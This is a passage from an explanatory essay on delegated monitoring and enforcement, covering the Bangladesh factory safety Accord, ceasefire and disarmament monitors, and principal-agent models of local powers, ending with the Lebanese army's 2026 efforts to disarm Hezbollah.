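The Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Cracks had appeared the day before, and factory managers had ordered the workers back inside. Auditors working for Western buyers had visited factories in the building, including one that TÜV Rheinland audited in 2012. Such audits mostly covered issues like working hours and child labour, and the auditors were not there to assess the building's structure.

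Within weeks, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the agreement covered about 1,600 factories with about two million workers. Brands and unions had equal votes on its steering committee, and the International Labour Organization provided a neutral chair.

The brands paid for the inspections through a common fund, each contributing according to how much it bought from Bangladesh. A chief safety inspector sent engineers to every factory, and factories could not choose their engineers. No single brand could dismiss the chief inspector over an inconvenient report.

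The Accord published a report and repair schedule for each factory, so workers, rival brands and journalists could see what the engineers had found and which repairs were late. A factory that refused to make repairs lost its business with every brand in the agreement, so it could not avoid the penalty by turning to a less demanding brand in the group. More than 100 factories eventually lost their business with these brands.

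The brands had to make sure that their suppliers could afford the repairs, and the unions could take any brand that failed to do so to binding arbitration. The unions brought two such cases, and both ended in settlements. In the second, in January 2018, a brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly towards repairs at its suppliers.

The first round of inspections found more than 80,000 hazards, an average of about 50 per factory, including missing fire doors, lockable exits and overloaded columns. By 2020 factories had corrected over 90% of these hazards, though most factories missed their original deadlines. The Accord's engineers counted a repair only after checking it.

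The engineers could protect workers only from the hazards they were there to inspect. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory that the Accord covered, and killed at least ten people. The Accord did not inspect boilers at the time but later added them to its inspections.

In 2020 the Accord handed its inspections in Bangladesh to a new local body, the RMG Sustainability Council. The brands have renewed their binding agreement with the unions, but factory owners now help govern the body that inspects them, with a third of the seats on its board.

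### What separates the four cases

| | Who could drop or overrule the monitor | What the monitor knew | What the delegating party saw | How the danger came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Its employer, Boeing | Several problems with MCAS | What Boeing chose or had to send | Two crashes |
| PIP | The manufacturer | Apparently nothing of the fraud | A certificate | Ruptured implants, then a government inspection |
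| Brumadinho | The mine owner | A narrow safety margin | A signed declaration | The collapse |
| Bangladesh Accord | A committee of brands and unions | Tens of thousands of hazards | Full reports, open to the public | The inspections themselves |

In the three failures, the monitored party could end the monitor's contract or career. This fits the studies of client-paid auditors, in which lenient auditors won repeat business. A Boeing representative's only source of income was the "client", Boeing itself.

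The cases also differ in whether monitors' doubts could reach anyone outside the company. At Boeing and Brumadinho, monitors expressed serious concerns only in internal messages. The Accord's engineers had to publish their findings, so the workers who used the building every day could have seen a softened report. Publication would not have helped at PIP, because the certifier had no finding to publish. Surprise visits or checks of purchase records would have been more useful there.

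The Accord also set its penalties before the inspectors found anything. The FAA and Brazil's mining agency had the power to stop an aircraft or close a dam, but they needed information that the companies and their monitors had not passed on.

The Accord's design may not have caused its better results. Its engineers were looking for problems such as missing fire doors, which are easier to recognise than flaws in flight software. They also had an unusual amount of money and public attention after one of the worst industrial disasters in history, and factories might have become safer in those years anyway.

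A group of mostly North American brands ran a rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which did not give unions an equal share of control or a comparable right to take brands to arbitration. It also inspected factories, published results and cut off those that refused repairs, and it reported that 93% of repairs were complete by the end of 2018. Progress was much slower at factories in a government programme not backed by these large buyers. This suggests that the threat of losing major customers mattered a great deal, while the separate effect of binding arbitration is harder to see. However, the factories were not assigned to the programmes at random, and those that sold to large Western brands probably had more money for repairs.

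The three cases are famous because inspection failed, so they are not evidence of how often delegated inspection fails. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure notes that US airlines flew more than ten million flights a year from 2010 to 2018, with a single passenger death in that whole period. The FAA was delegating much of its certification work at the time. This record does not prove that delegation was safe, since a design flaw can exist for years before it kills anyone, but any estimate of a failure rate has to include the aircraft that did not crash.

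The fact that the monitored party paid the monitor in all three cases is also weak evidence that payment matters. Suppose that 90% of industrial inspectors are paid by the companies they inspect, and that this has no effect on their honesty. Three failures chosen at random would still all involve such inspectors 73% of the time (0.9^3). To learn whether payment matters, we would need to compare many inspectors who are paid this way with many who are not, including inspectors of factories, implants and dams that never made the news.

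## Third-party monitors of ceasefires and disarmament

After a war, there is often nobody with the power over both sides that a regulator has over an airline or a dam operator, so the two sides invite an outsider, such as the United Nations (UN), to watch the ceasefire. Each side is both a delegating party, because it relies on the monitor's reports about its enemy, and a monitored party. Each would like the monitor to be strict with the other side and lenient with its own. About a third of the more than 2,000 ceasefires reached between 1989 and 2018 provided for third-party monitoring.

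### Why armed groups need an outsider

Between 1940 and 1990, 55% of wars between states ended in a negotiated settlement, but only 20% of civil wars did. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, attributes the difference to the need for the two sides in a civil war to merge or disband their armies, whereas two states can make peace and keep theirs. A group that has disarmed can neither enforce the agreement nor survive an attack. Its enemy may promise not to attack, but the promise is hardest to believe once the group has disarmed, because that is when the enemy would gain most by breaking it. This is known as a commitment problem, and disarming in stages only postpones it.

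Suppose a rebel group values peace at 100, continued war at 40, and being attacked after it has disarmed at −1,000. If it sees a 10% chance of such an attack, disarming is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, so the group fights on even though both sides may sincerely want peace. A monitor might notice preparations for an attack early enough for the group to take back its weapons and return to war. If the group expects the monitor to give timely warning of 80% of attacks, disarming is worth about 73 and the group accepts. To disarm, it needs to believe that the monitor would give timely warning of at least about 48% of attacks.

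A warning is useful to a disarming group only while it can still rearm. After that, the group needs someone who will fight on its behalf, which is why Walter emphasises guarantees rather than observation. She argues that a guarantee is credible only if the outside power has its own interest in the settlement, enough force to punish either side, and some way to show its resolve. Britain showed its resolve in Zimbabwe in 1979 by stationing about 1,200 Commonwealth troops in the areas where the rebels assembled. Rhodesian forces could not attack the rebels there without risking a fight with Britain.

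Walter examined 41 civil wars. All six with an outside guarantee ended in a settlement, compared with two of the other 35. Many of those 35 never reached formal talks, so it is fairer to compare only the 17 of the 41 wars that did. Of these, settlements succeeded in all six wars with a guarantee and in two of the 11 without one. The two that succeeded without a guarantee, Colombia and Yemen, support her explanation, because neither side in either war had an organised partisan army to disband.

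Six cases is a small sample, and some of the successes are debatable. Walter counts Lebanon's 1976 agreement as a success, although historians usually date the country's civil war from 1975 to 1990. Outside powers may also offer guarantees mainly when they expect a deal to hold. Dwyer (2017) notes in *Window for Peace* that nobody had systematically studied how such guarantees come about.

The guarantees also varied widely, from 14,000 US troops in Lebanon in 1958 to a personal promise by the Ethiopian emperor to Sudanese rebels in 1972. Weaker guarantees tended to accompany agreements that left each side with more of its own strength, because sides that were less exposed needed less from the outsider. In Sudan, for example, northerners and southerners were to share the army's southern command equally.

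### Why neither side can judge the monitor

The rebels in the example need a monitor that would give timely warning at least 48% of the time, but they can do little to find out whether theirs would. If the monitor notices 80% of attack preparations in places it can visit, and the government closes a random half of the country to it, it notices only 40% overall, which is too few. If the government instead chooses which half to close and makes its preparations there, the monitor may notice none.

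Both sides could read the monitor's reports and still not know how much it was missing. In October 2022, monitors in South Sudan could not get into a camp at Wunaliet where the agreement required forces to assemble. In reporting this, they disclosed that they had last visited 20 months earlier and that nobody had answered their letter of complaint. The monitors also published nothing on child soldiers until nine months into the war, and then nothing more for almost six months, although their use was common throughout. Readers could not tell whether the monitors had failed to see it or had chosen not to mention it.

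Each side has one way to test the monitor: it can break the ceasefire itself and see whether the monitor reports the violation. This works like a planted violation, but the side learns only how well the monitor watches it, not how well the monitor watches its enemy. A side that finds the monitor easy to fool learns that it can cheat and has reason to fear that its enemy is cheating too.

A monitor usually needs the consent of the parties it watches and the support of the governments that sponsor it. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) monitored the ceasefire in eastern Ukraine, where armed groups often blocked its patrols. The mission recorded more than 1.5 million ceasefire violations between 2016 and 2021, or nearly 700 a day, according to GPPi (2025), a Berlin research institute. The OSCE decides by consensus and both Russia and Ukraine are members, so either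 could end the mission. Russia voted against extending it shortly after launching its full-scale invasion in 2022.

The mission in Ukraine looked for violations and published what it saw, but it generally did not say which side was responsible, and nobody punished the violators. GPPi warns that ceasefire monitoring can create an illusion of progress and help to freeze a conflict. Sponsors who have staked their reputation on an agreement may prefer that illusion to a report that the agreement has failed. A monitor who wants to save the agreement may share that preference, as in Sanchez and Urpelainen's model of treaty monitors.

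### Whether the third party should be neutral

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that a neutral mediator is not believable when it tries to persuade one side to make a concession by warning that the other will otherwise fight.

Suppose a state holds some disputed territory. It would lose 30 units of value by giving part of it away and 80 by fighting a war, so it should concede if it thinks the chance of war is above 37.5%. A mediator has studied the rival and privately puts the chance at either 20% or 80%. If the mediator cares only about peace, it will advise a concession in both cases, because it wants to avoid even a 20% chance of war and loses nothing when the state gives up territory. The state knows this, so it learns nothing from the advice.

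| What the mediator wants | Advice if it puts the chance of war at 20% | Advice at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Only peace | Concede | Concede |
| Peace and a good deal for the rival | Concede | Concede |
| The same things as the state that holds the territory | Hold firm | Concede |
| The territory, much more than that state does | Hold firm | Hold firm |

Only the third mediator's advice depends on what it knows. This mediator would have told the state to hold firm if the rival were probably bluffing, so the state can believe its warning that the rival will fight. Kydd uses this to explain why Argentina's generals ignored US Secretary of State Alexander Haig when he warned them in 1982 that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Haig was right, but he sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give the same warning if Britain had been bluffing. In 1999 Serbia's leader, Slobodan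 Milosevic, accepted NATO's terms over Kosovo after a similar warning from Russia, which was friendly to Serbia.

Two cases can only illustrate the model, and Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which Russia's interests had already diverged from Milosevic's. He also points out that a mediator close to one side may know little about the other, whose intentions it has to report.

A ceasefire monitor must help each side judge whether the other is keeping its word. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, finds that a mediator biased towards one side fails at this because it would vouch for that side whatever it did. A mediator that wants only cooperation also fails, because it would vouch for everybody. In a single encounter, a credible mediator cares about the dispute, holds a moderate position on it and does not stand to lose too much from conflict. A reputation for honesty can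 make up for some bias or indifference, which gives an organisation that monitors many ceasefires an advantage over one that monitors a single war.

Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, disputes the case for biased mediators. He argues that they are relatively ineffective and that the mediators most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to volunteer. If he is right about who volunteers, studies that compare the success rates of biased and neutral mediators use unrepresentative samples of both.

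A laboratory can avoid this problem by assigning monitors at random. Oestman and Wilson (2023), in *The Effect of Biased Peacekeepers on Building Trust*, divided 144 people into groups and let them destroy each other's lottery tickets to create some hostility. Members of one group then chose how much money to send to members of the other. The amount tripled, and the recipient decided how much to return. Half the time an accident destroyed some or all of the returned money, so a sender who got nothing back could not tell whether the recipient had kept everything or an accident had destroyed what was returned. In one version a computerised monitor truthfully reported whether an accident had occurred, in another it gave false reports half the time in the recipient's favour, and in a third there was no monitor.

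People sent more on average with the honest monitor than with the biased one, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.11). Recipients also returned a larger share under the honest monitor, though this difference was not clearly statistically significant (p = 0.06). The clearest result was that recipients returned more under the biased monitor than with no monitor. The tests probably overstate the significance of all these results, because they treated each person's four decisions as if four different people had made them. The experimenters also told the players how often the monitor lied, which is what the parties to a real ceasefire would most like to know.

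### The evidence on peacekeeping and verification

According to Columbia Magazine, the political scientist Page Fortna studied 60 civil wars that reached a ceasefire between 1989 and 2000, about half of which received UN peacekeepers. After accounting for other differences between the wars, she found that peacekeepers reduced the chance of renewed fighting within five years by 50–80%. The benefit appeared both for well-armed forces and for missions that the parties had invited only to observe disarmament, elections and reforms.

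The adjustment for other differences matters because peacekeepers don't go to ceasefires at random. Suppose that, without peacekeepers, 30 fragile ceasefires each have a 60% chance of collapse and 30 solid ones each have a 20% chance. If peacekeepers halve the risk but go to 24 fragile ceasefires and six solid ones, 26% of their ceasefires collapse, compared with 28% of the rest, so they look almost useless. If they have no effect but go to 24 solid ceasefires and six fragile ones, the figures are 28% and 52%, so they look very effective. Fortna therefore first examined where peacekeepers go and concluded that they tend to go to the harder cases, in which case raw comparisons would understate their effect. However, she could adjust only for measured differences, which do not include the parties' private willingness to keep the peace.

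Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020), in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, reviewed the many studies since then and concluded that the link between peacekeeping and peace is remarkably strong, despite peacekeeping's well-known problems. They called for more research on which practices, mandates and kinds of mission work. Like the audit reform in Gujarat, a peacekeeping mission combines several measures. It brings soldiers, money, mediators and jobs as well as monitors, so its success does not show that the monitoring helped.

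*Liberal Peace Implementation and the Durability of Post-war Peace* examines 34 comprehensive peace agreements signed after the Cold War. In ten cases, the signatories went back to war with each other within a decade. The study reports that peace lasted longer when UN peacekeepers were present, but not when the agreement had verification mechanisms.

With so few agreements, a study could easily miss a real benefit. Suppose half the agreements had verification and it cut the risk of war from about 40% to 20%. We would expect roughly seven failures without verification and three with it, which would not be a statistically significant difference. Verification might also help in ways this measure doesn't capture, such as getting more of the promised reforms carried out. Still, the result fits Walter's argument that a group giving up its weapons needs protection as well as information.

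PeaceRep's *Ceasefire monitoring* (2021) considers monitoring better suited to building confidence and keeping the two sides in contact than to policing violations. Monitoring is often most needed where the parties lack real commitment, but in those cases it is unlikely to work and might make things worse.

### How accurate monitoring can encourage violations

Monitoring might make things worse even when the monitors are honest and their reports are true, because the parties also read the reports and can learn what the monitors look for, how often they visit and what happens to a side that turns them away. The report on Wunaliet showed every armed group in South Sudan that it could keep monitors out of a camp for months with few consequences.

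Reports can also show each side which violations would attract attention, and a side can use that knowledge to put pressure on its enemy or on the mission. In March 1999, Yugoslav police threatened to obstruct aid convoys in Kosovo after international monitors helped escort one. The monitors put the threat in their national report, which showed the police that obstructing aid would get a reaction.

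Parties can also exploit the definitions monitors use. In 2019 the monitors in South Sudan stressed the need to distinguish violence related to the war from cattle raids and traditional rivalries. The distinction was sensible, but it gave commanders an incentive to pass off an attack as a cattle raid. New monitoring equipment can also become a target. Once a mission relies on drones, a group can stop it from observing by jamming or shooting at one, which is a less serious breach than attacking a patrol.

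These examples show what a party could learn, but they don't show that any party broke a ceasefire because of it. Most of the statistical evidence still links credible monitoring with longer and less violent ceasefires. Reports can also encourage compliance by turning a vague promise into a specific demand. In January 1999 the Kosovo monitors asked for access to all detention sites, which their agreement did not explicitly mention, and by mid-February they had entered one run by the Kosovo Liberation Army. A mission could reduce the risk by publishing the violations it finds but keeping its patrol schedule and methods secret, although this would make its work even harder for outsiders to judge.

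### Secret disarmament in Northern Ireland

In 1997 the British and Irish governments set up an international commission, led by the Canadian general John de Chastelain, to oversee the disarmament of paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland. The most important group, the Irish Republican Army (IRA), had fought for decades to end British rule. It would destroy its weapons only in secret, partly because pictures of the event would look like surrender. The commission therefore had to keep the details confidential and could not publish photographs or an inventory.

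The commission's secrecy gave it access but made its reports hard to believe. In October 2003 de Chastelain announced that the IRA had put a substantial quantity of arms beyond use, but could not say what they were. David Trimble, then the leading unionist (a supporter of union with Britain), said this was not enough, and a planned political deal collapsed. Another deal failed in December 2004 when the IRA rejected a demand by Ian Paisley's Democratic Unionist Party for photographs.

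The IRA did agree to let two clergymen watch. Alec Reid was a Catholic priest who had long acted as a go-between for republicans, and Harold Good was a former president of the Methodist Church in Ireland. In September 2005 they spent days with the commissioners as the IRA destroyed its weapons. The commission then announced that the IRA had given up its entire arsenal, and the two men said they had no doubt it had disarmed.

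The clergymen could confirm that the commissioners had counted and destroyed a large number of weapons, which helped reassure anyone who suspected that the commission was exaggerating to rescue the peace process. Good was more credible to Protestants than Reid for the reason Kydd gives, that a member of their own community had less to gain from misleading them.

But neither man could tell whether the IRA had kept other weapons somewhere else. The commission could check this only by comparing its secret inventory with estimates by the British and Irish security forces. The two were consistent, but if the IRA had 1,000 rifles and the estimates could be wrong by a tenth, it could have kept 100 without anyone noticing.

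Paisley remained unconvinced, objecting that there were still no photographs or inventory and that the IRA had approved the witnesses. Reid's credibility with unionists suffered further that October, when he compared their past treatment of Catholics with the Nazis' treatment of Jews, a remark for which he apologised.

In early 2006 a second body, the Independent Monitoring Commission, said it had received reports that the IRA had kept some of its weapons. De Chastelain's commission had asked the Irish police, who had no such intelligence, and it stood by its conclusion. The public could not compare the evidence behind the two positions. But the Independent Monitoring Commission did not think the IRA's leaders planned to return to violence, and in later reports it described them as dismantling the organisation's military structures.

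Paisley's party entered government with Sinn Féin, the IRA's political ally, in May 2007, still without photographs of the disarmament. By then unionists had seen for themselves that the IRA had gone almost two years without a campaign and that Sinn Féin had agreed to support the police. Unlike the groups in Walter's theory, they had never had to disarm in return, and the British state still had its army and police, so they could wait and see whether the monitor had been right.

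### Missing reports in Darfur

The UN and the African Union ran a joint peacekeeping mission in Darfur, in western Sudan, from the end of 2007 until 2020. Its tasks included protecting civilians and reporting on violence, much of it committed by Sudanese government forces and allied militias. The mission depended on the same government for visas, flights and permission to travel.

Aicha Elbasri, the mission's spokesperson, resigned in 2013. She accused the mission of hiding attacks on civilians and on its own peacekeepers. She also leaked internal documents to the magazine *Foreign Policy*, which published its account in April 2014. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court called for an inquiry, and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, ordered a review.

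The reviewers examined 16 incidents and reported in October 2014 that they had found no evidence that the mission intentionally covered up crimes. But in five of the incidents, all involving possible wrongdoing by government or pro-government forces, the mission had not sent headquarters full reports. The reviewers said the mission tended to under-report unless staff were certain of the facts. They also criticised it for not commenting to the media when it could have.

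The reviewers chose incidents that had already attracted allegations, so five out of 16 is not an estimate of how often the mission left things out. It is more informative that the omissions all favoured the party whose consent the mission needed. This could happen without any order to conceal. A government that controls the roads can keep investigators away from the evidence they need to be certain, so a rule of reporting only what is certain protects the government more than the rebels.

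Events a few days after the review's release illustrated the danger. A radio station reported that Sudanese soldiers had raped many women in the town of Tabit. The army first turned the peacekeepers away, then let them in on 9 November, but soldiers and security officials were present during interviews. The mission announced it had found no evidence of rape. Human Rights Watch, which interviewed residents by telephone, later documented the rape of at least 221 women and girls.

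The peacekeepers had visited Tabit and asked questions, so they were not simply shirking. But no victim could safely answer in front of soldiers, and the peacekeepers' clean report was worse than no report because it supported the government's denials. The mission should at least have said in its announcement that it had been unable to interview anyone in private.

### The end of the UN force in Lebanon

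The UN Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL) has been in the south of the country since 1978. After Israel and the armed group Hezbollah fought a war in 2006, the Security Council enlarged the force and asked it to monitor the end of hostilities and help the Lebanese army keep the border area free of unauthorised weapons.

Hezbollah built up a large arsenal there anyway. UNIFIL's patrols could not normally search private property without the Lebanese army, and local people often blocked their way. The UN described many of these obstructions in its regular reports, so a careful reader could see that the lack of reported weapons was weak evidence that there were none. Israel concluded that the force had failed.

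After another war, Israel and Lebanon agreed a new ceasefire in November 2024, and the United States chaired a separate committee to supervise it. In the ceasefire's first year, UNIFIL recorded about 10,000 Israeli violations by air and on the ground, and found more than 360 abandoned weapons caches. Israel said its strikes were stopping Hezbollah from rearming. As in Ukraine, the monitor could not stop the violations it recorded.

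In August 2025 the Security Council extended UNIFIL's mandate for the last time, until 31 December 2026. As of early December 2026, the force is in its final month of operations, after which it has a year to withdraw. The Council also asked the Secretary-General for options for monitoring the border with Israel after the force leaves. Responsibility for security in southern Lebanon will then fall to the Lebanese army, whose willingness to confront Hezbollah has been in doubt since 2006.

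## Delegating enforcement to a local power

When UNIFIL leaves, the Lebanese army will have to seize weapons as well as look for them. Powerful states often rely on a *local power*, meaning a government, army or militia that can suppress violence more cheaply than their own troops could. Rome relied on client kings and tribes along much of its frontier, and Israel relied on the Palestinian Authority after the Oslo agreement of 1993. The outside state, as the delegating party, can count attacks but rarely sees how hard the local power tried to prevent them, so a year with few attacks may be the result of luck rather than effort.

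### Why punishment follows honest effort

*The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (Padró i Miquel and Yared, 2012) models this relationship with three frictions. The local power cannot commit to making an effort, the state cannot see whether it does, and the state cannot commit to carrying out its own promises and threats.

Suppose the state loses 200 in a large attack. Each year, the chance of one is 10% if a militia works to prevent attacks, 50% if it doesn't, and 25% if the state sends its own troops instead. The state's average yearly loss is therefore 20, 100 or 50, respectively. The militia loses 10 a year by doing the work and would lose 40 if the state's troops took over, so both sides are better off if the militia does the work than if the state sends troops. But if they dealt with each other only once, the militia would avoid the work to save 10, so the state would send troops.

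The state can change this by threatening to intervene after every attack. The militia's effort cuts the chance of an attack by 40 percentage points, so the effort is worthwhile if an intervention lowers the militia's payoff by at least 10 / 0.4 = 25. The militia then does its job, and the state can infer that any attack that still happens is bad luck. The state has to intervene anyway, because the militia would stop trying if it expected to be forgiven.

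The state can intervene less often if each intervention is harsher. If the militia loses 100 from an intervention instead of 25, the state can ignore three attacks in four, and the yearly chance of intervention falls from 10% to 2.5%. In the full model, attacks vary in size, and the state intervenes only after those above a threshold, because the largest attacks are the best evidence that the militia neglected its task.

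If the state could commit itself, it would threaten to intervene forever. That threat isn't credible, because the state can always switch to direct control with the least force needed, at a cost of 50 a year. Any force beyond that, such as a curfew on quiet neighbourhoods, prevents no attacks and only hurts people. The state will use it only if it expects enough peaceful years afterwards. A year of intervention that costs 80 is 30 worse than direct control and a year of cooperation is 30 better, so the state will spend at most half its time intervening.

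| Force used | Yearly cost to the state | Yearly harm to the militia | Largest credible share of time spent intervening | Militia's average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 50 | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Light | 60 | 65 | 75% | 51 |
| Moderate | 80 | 100 | 50% | 55 |
| Severe | 110 | 120 | 33% | 47 |

The shares are calculated from the start of an intervention and give later years less weight. The last column includes the 10 that the militia spends in each peaceful year. Moderate force is the worst punishment the state can credibly threaten, because severe force does more harm each year but the state would have to stop sooner.

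The state uses more force when preventing attacks becomes more burdensome for the local power, when attacks do more harm to the state, or when using force has fewer drawbacks for the state, for instance because other countries object less. The first change also makes interventions more frequent and shorter. The other two make interventions less frequent and may make them longer or shorter.

Besides using force, the state can pay for quiet periods and stop paying after attacks, although a run of early bad luck may still lead to repeated interventions. If a local leader is easy to replace, dismissal works better than force. If the militia could pay unlimited fines, the state would never need to intervene, but the militia, like an inspector without savings, cannot post a large enough bond.

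The historical cases fit the model loosely. After Germanic tribes destroyed three Roman legions in AD 9, Rome fought a brutal campaign in AD 14–16, then went back to managing the frontier through local leaders. Israel used increasing force in the Palestinian territories from 1996 until it retook the West Bank in 2002. Padró i Miquel and Yared find all three of the changes above in that period, so we cannot tell from this case which one mattered. Anger and electoral politics could also produce a cycle of attacks and reprisals. Padró i Miquel and Yared do not claim that Israel's policy was optimal.

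The model also assumes that intervention leaves the local power as capable as before. A 2010 draft by Padró i Miquel and Yared finds similar results when harsh force makes the local power more hostile, but force can also make it less capable, for example by destroying police stations. If the militia's effort then reduced the chance of an attack only from 50% to 45%, the harm to the militia from an intervention would have to be 200, rather than 25, to make that effort worthwhile.

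### An ally that profits from the problem

Better monitoring would not always help. *Why Some Persistent Problems Persist* (Powell 2019) assumes that the state sees exactly how hard its ally tries, and finds that the state may still get very little for its money.

Suppose insurgents cost a state 200 a year, and it pays an ally 100 a year to get rid of them. The state would rather live with the insurgents than fight them itself. Success would cost the ally 50 a year forever, because the insurgents' supporters would become its enemies. Both sides value each year 10% less than the one before, so the ally counts this lasting cost as 50 / 0.1 = 500.

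The ally takes this year's payment and then chooses e, the chance that it solves the problem this year. If it does nothing, the state stops paying for good. If it tries, it loses 500 with probability e, and otherwise keeps an arrangement worth 90. (When the ally is making as much effort as it is willing to, it is indifferent between carrying on and walking away with next year's 100, which is worth 90 today.) It will therefore try only as long as

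e × 500 ≤ (1 − e) × 90.

This gives a maximum effort by the ally of about 15% a year, so the problem lasts more than six years on average. If the two sides value each year only 1% less than the one before, the lasting cost rises to 5,000 and the arrangement is worth 99. The ally's maximum effort falls to 1.9%, and the problem lasts about 50 years. The state keeps paying throughout because it prefers a small chance of success to none.

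If the state could bind itself to pay the ally 60 a year after the insurgents had gone, the problem would end at once. The ally would be 10 better off every year, and the state would save 140. But with the insurgents gone, the state would have no reason to keep paying, and the ally knows this.

Powell applies the model to US aid to Pakistan. Aid rose from $141 million in 1979 to almost $1.3 billion in 1988, while Pakistan was passing weapons to Afghans fighting Soviet troops. By 1992, after those troops had left, it had fallen below $35 million. After the attacks of September 2001, aid averaged over $2.3 billion a year for the rest of the decade, yet Pakistan did little about the Afghan Taliban's havens on its territory. Ryan Crocker, a former US ambassador, said Pakistanis expected the Americans to leave and Pakistan to face alone an enemy it had made at America's request.

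Pakistan also saw the Taliban as a source of influence in Afghanistan, so it might have made little effort against them even if it had trusted the US to stay. Because the US never made a credible long-term commitment, we can't tell whether this interest or distrust of the US mattered more.

Paying an ally to hold a problem in check can work better than paying for a permanent solution. In a version of the model about nuclear programmes, a state that only suspends its programme can restart it if the payments stop, so the threat remains. With the numbers above, any yearly payment between about 56 and 200 could sustain a suspension.

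### Governments that cannot control their own armed groups

This section has so far treated the local power as a single actor, but many governments that want to keep an agreement have armed groups on their territory that do not. A neighbour can help pay for the government's enforcement, tolerate the violations, or go to war.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of it. Normally, some peaceful division would leave both better off than fighting. But suppose one government would have to spend 30 to restrain a militia whose raids would otherwise do 40 in damage to the two states. If a war would both settle the dispute and break up the militia, peace wastes more than war whether or not the government restrains the militia. The neighbour may then attack even though the government never wanted to cheat.

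A local power's incentive to enforce also depends on who suffers from the violations. Smuggling deprives a government of customs revenue, which gives it a reason to act. It has much less reason to stop raids that hurt only its neighbour, and its promises to stop them are harder to believe.

In March 1916, fighters led by Pancho Villa crossed from Mexico and attacked the town of Columbus, New Mexico. Mexico's president, Venustiano Carranza, was fighting rebels in the north and south with an unreliable army and could not contain them, so the US sent in troops. They left early in 1917, after the raids had stopped and Carranza's forces had shown they could take on Villa's. The US decision fits the reasoning that a state intervenes directly when the local government cannot enforce order itself, although President Wilson also faced public anger in an election year.

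In 1990 Moscow was willing to withdraw its soldiers from East Germany, but they were badly housed and stood to lose their savings, and nobody was sure they would obey. West Germany subsidised their compliance by letting them exchange their savings for its own currency and paying for new housing in the Soviet Union.

### Nine local powers compared

*Proxy Wars* (2019), edited by Eli Berman and David Lake, compares nine cases in which states relied on local powers, from German-occupied Denmark to Iraq after 2003. Local powers usually complied when the outside state rewarded and punished them based on their conduct, in ways that suited the local leader's political position. When the two sides' interests diverged too far, the outside state had to act directly or give up.

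Under German occupation, Denmark's government kept order for three years in return for considerable autonomy. In August 1943 it refused to introduce the death penalty for sabotage, and Germany imposed military rule. In Iraq, the United States backed Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki with few conditions and got little of the power-sharing it wanted.

These nine cases support the general claim that incentives matter, but they are too few to cleanly separate the effect of incentives from that of shared interests. A state can more easily make believable promises to a leader whose aims it shares, and that leader would probably have tried harder anyway.

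### The Lebanese army and Hezbollah

The November 2024 ceasefire made the Lebanese authorities responsible for dismantling Hezbollah's military sites, starting south of the Litani River, about 30 kilometres from the Israeli border. The agreement was vague about the rest of the country, and Hezbollah insists that it applies only south of the river, according to AP's *Lebanese military moves to new phase of disarming non-state groups like Hezbollah* (2026).

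In January 2026 the army announced that it had completed this first phase, except for some tunnels and explosives and the land that Israel still held. Israel called the effort encouraging but "far from sufficient". Its foreign ministry claimed that Hezbollah was rearming faster than it was losing weapons and that some soldiers were cooperating with the group (JNS's *Lebanese army claims first phase of Hezbollah disarmament complete*). Lebanese officials and UNIFIL had seen nothing to support the claim of rearmament (The National's *Israel warns Lebanese army efforts to disarm Hezbollah encouraging but not sufficient*, 2026), but this is weak evidence against it because UNIFIL has limited powers to search.

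Heavy fighting resumed in March. Lebanon's health ministry counted at least 4,390 deaths by 5 November, according to El Balad's Arabic-language *اليونيفيل تبدأ تسليم مواقعها للجيش اللبناني في الجنوب*. Under a US-brokered framework signed on 26 June, Israel is to withdraw in stages as the Lebanese army takes control and verifiably disarms Hezbollah.

The Lebanese army began with three pilot villages in July. Naharnet's *What will Lebanese Army do in pilot zones?* (2026) reported that a US official described the pilot zones as "real progress", while an Israeli official called the first withdrawal a test of the army. The governments had not yet agreed who would judge the results. In August, Lebanon and Israel agreed on a shortlist of countries that might send troops to judge them, after Israel and the United States had reportedly vetoed France (Gebeily, 2026, *Lebanon, Israel agree shortlist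 of countries that could send troops*). Before talks in Florida in October, a Lebanese source complained that Israel wanted to check the villages through a direct operations room with the army, according to Ynetnews' *Israel, Lebanon hold US-mediated military talks as tensions mount over Hezbollah disarmament*. The talks produced no agreement on verification, and by mid-November nobody had certified any of the villages (Eurasia Review's *A Little Headroom In Lebanon*).

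The army says it has seized weapons in the pilot villages, but Israeli officials say it avoids searching private homes. Ynetnews' *Hezbollah is back* describes medical and charitable groups linked to Hezbollah returning to the villages, sometimes working alongside soldiers. Their return shows that Hezbollah still has influence there, but not that it has weapons there. In November the US ambassador was still pressing Hezbollah to disarm "voluntarily" (Arab News, *US ambassador presses Hezbollah to disarm ‘voluntarily’ as Lebanon weighs security*, 2026), which suggests that Washington was not counting on the army to use force.

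The government took a bigger risk on 1 December, when the cabinet sent a case about a seized shipment of Hezbollah explosives to a state-security court that allows no appeals. It was the cabinet's first such step against the group. Hezbollah responded with four days of roadblocks, and a soldier died after a car struck him (Cruise, 2026, *Lebanon's Hezbollah Showdown Moves From the Cabinet to the Street*). Protesters were still clashing with the army on 4 December (Houssari, 2026, *Hezbollah warns of ‘surprises’ as clashes with Lebanese army continue*).

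### Is the army unable or unwilling?

The Washington Institute's *Lebanon’s Framework Is Stuck in Neutral* blames a lack of political will rather than a lack of capability. There is evidence for both. The army has fewer than 80,000 personnel, paid about 30% of what they earned before 2019, and in January it was short of equipment to destroy the caches it had found. But a military official said that month that "civil peace" was the priority, and L'Orient-Le Jour's French-language *L’armée libanaise peut-elle réellement désarmer le Hezbollah ?* (2026) reports that the army responds to calls to use force by warning of civil war.

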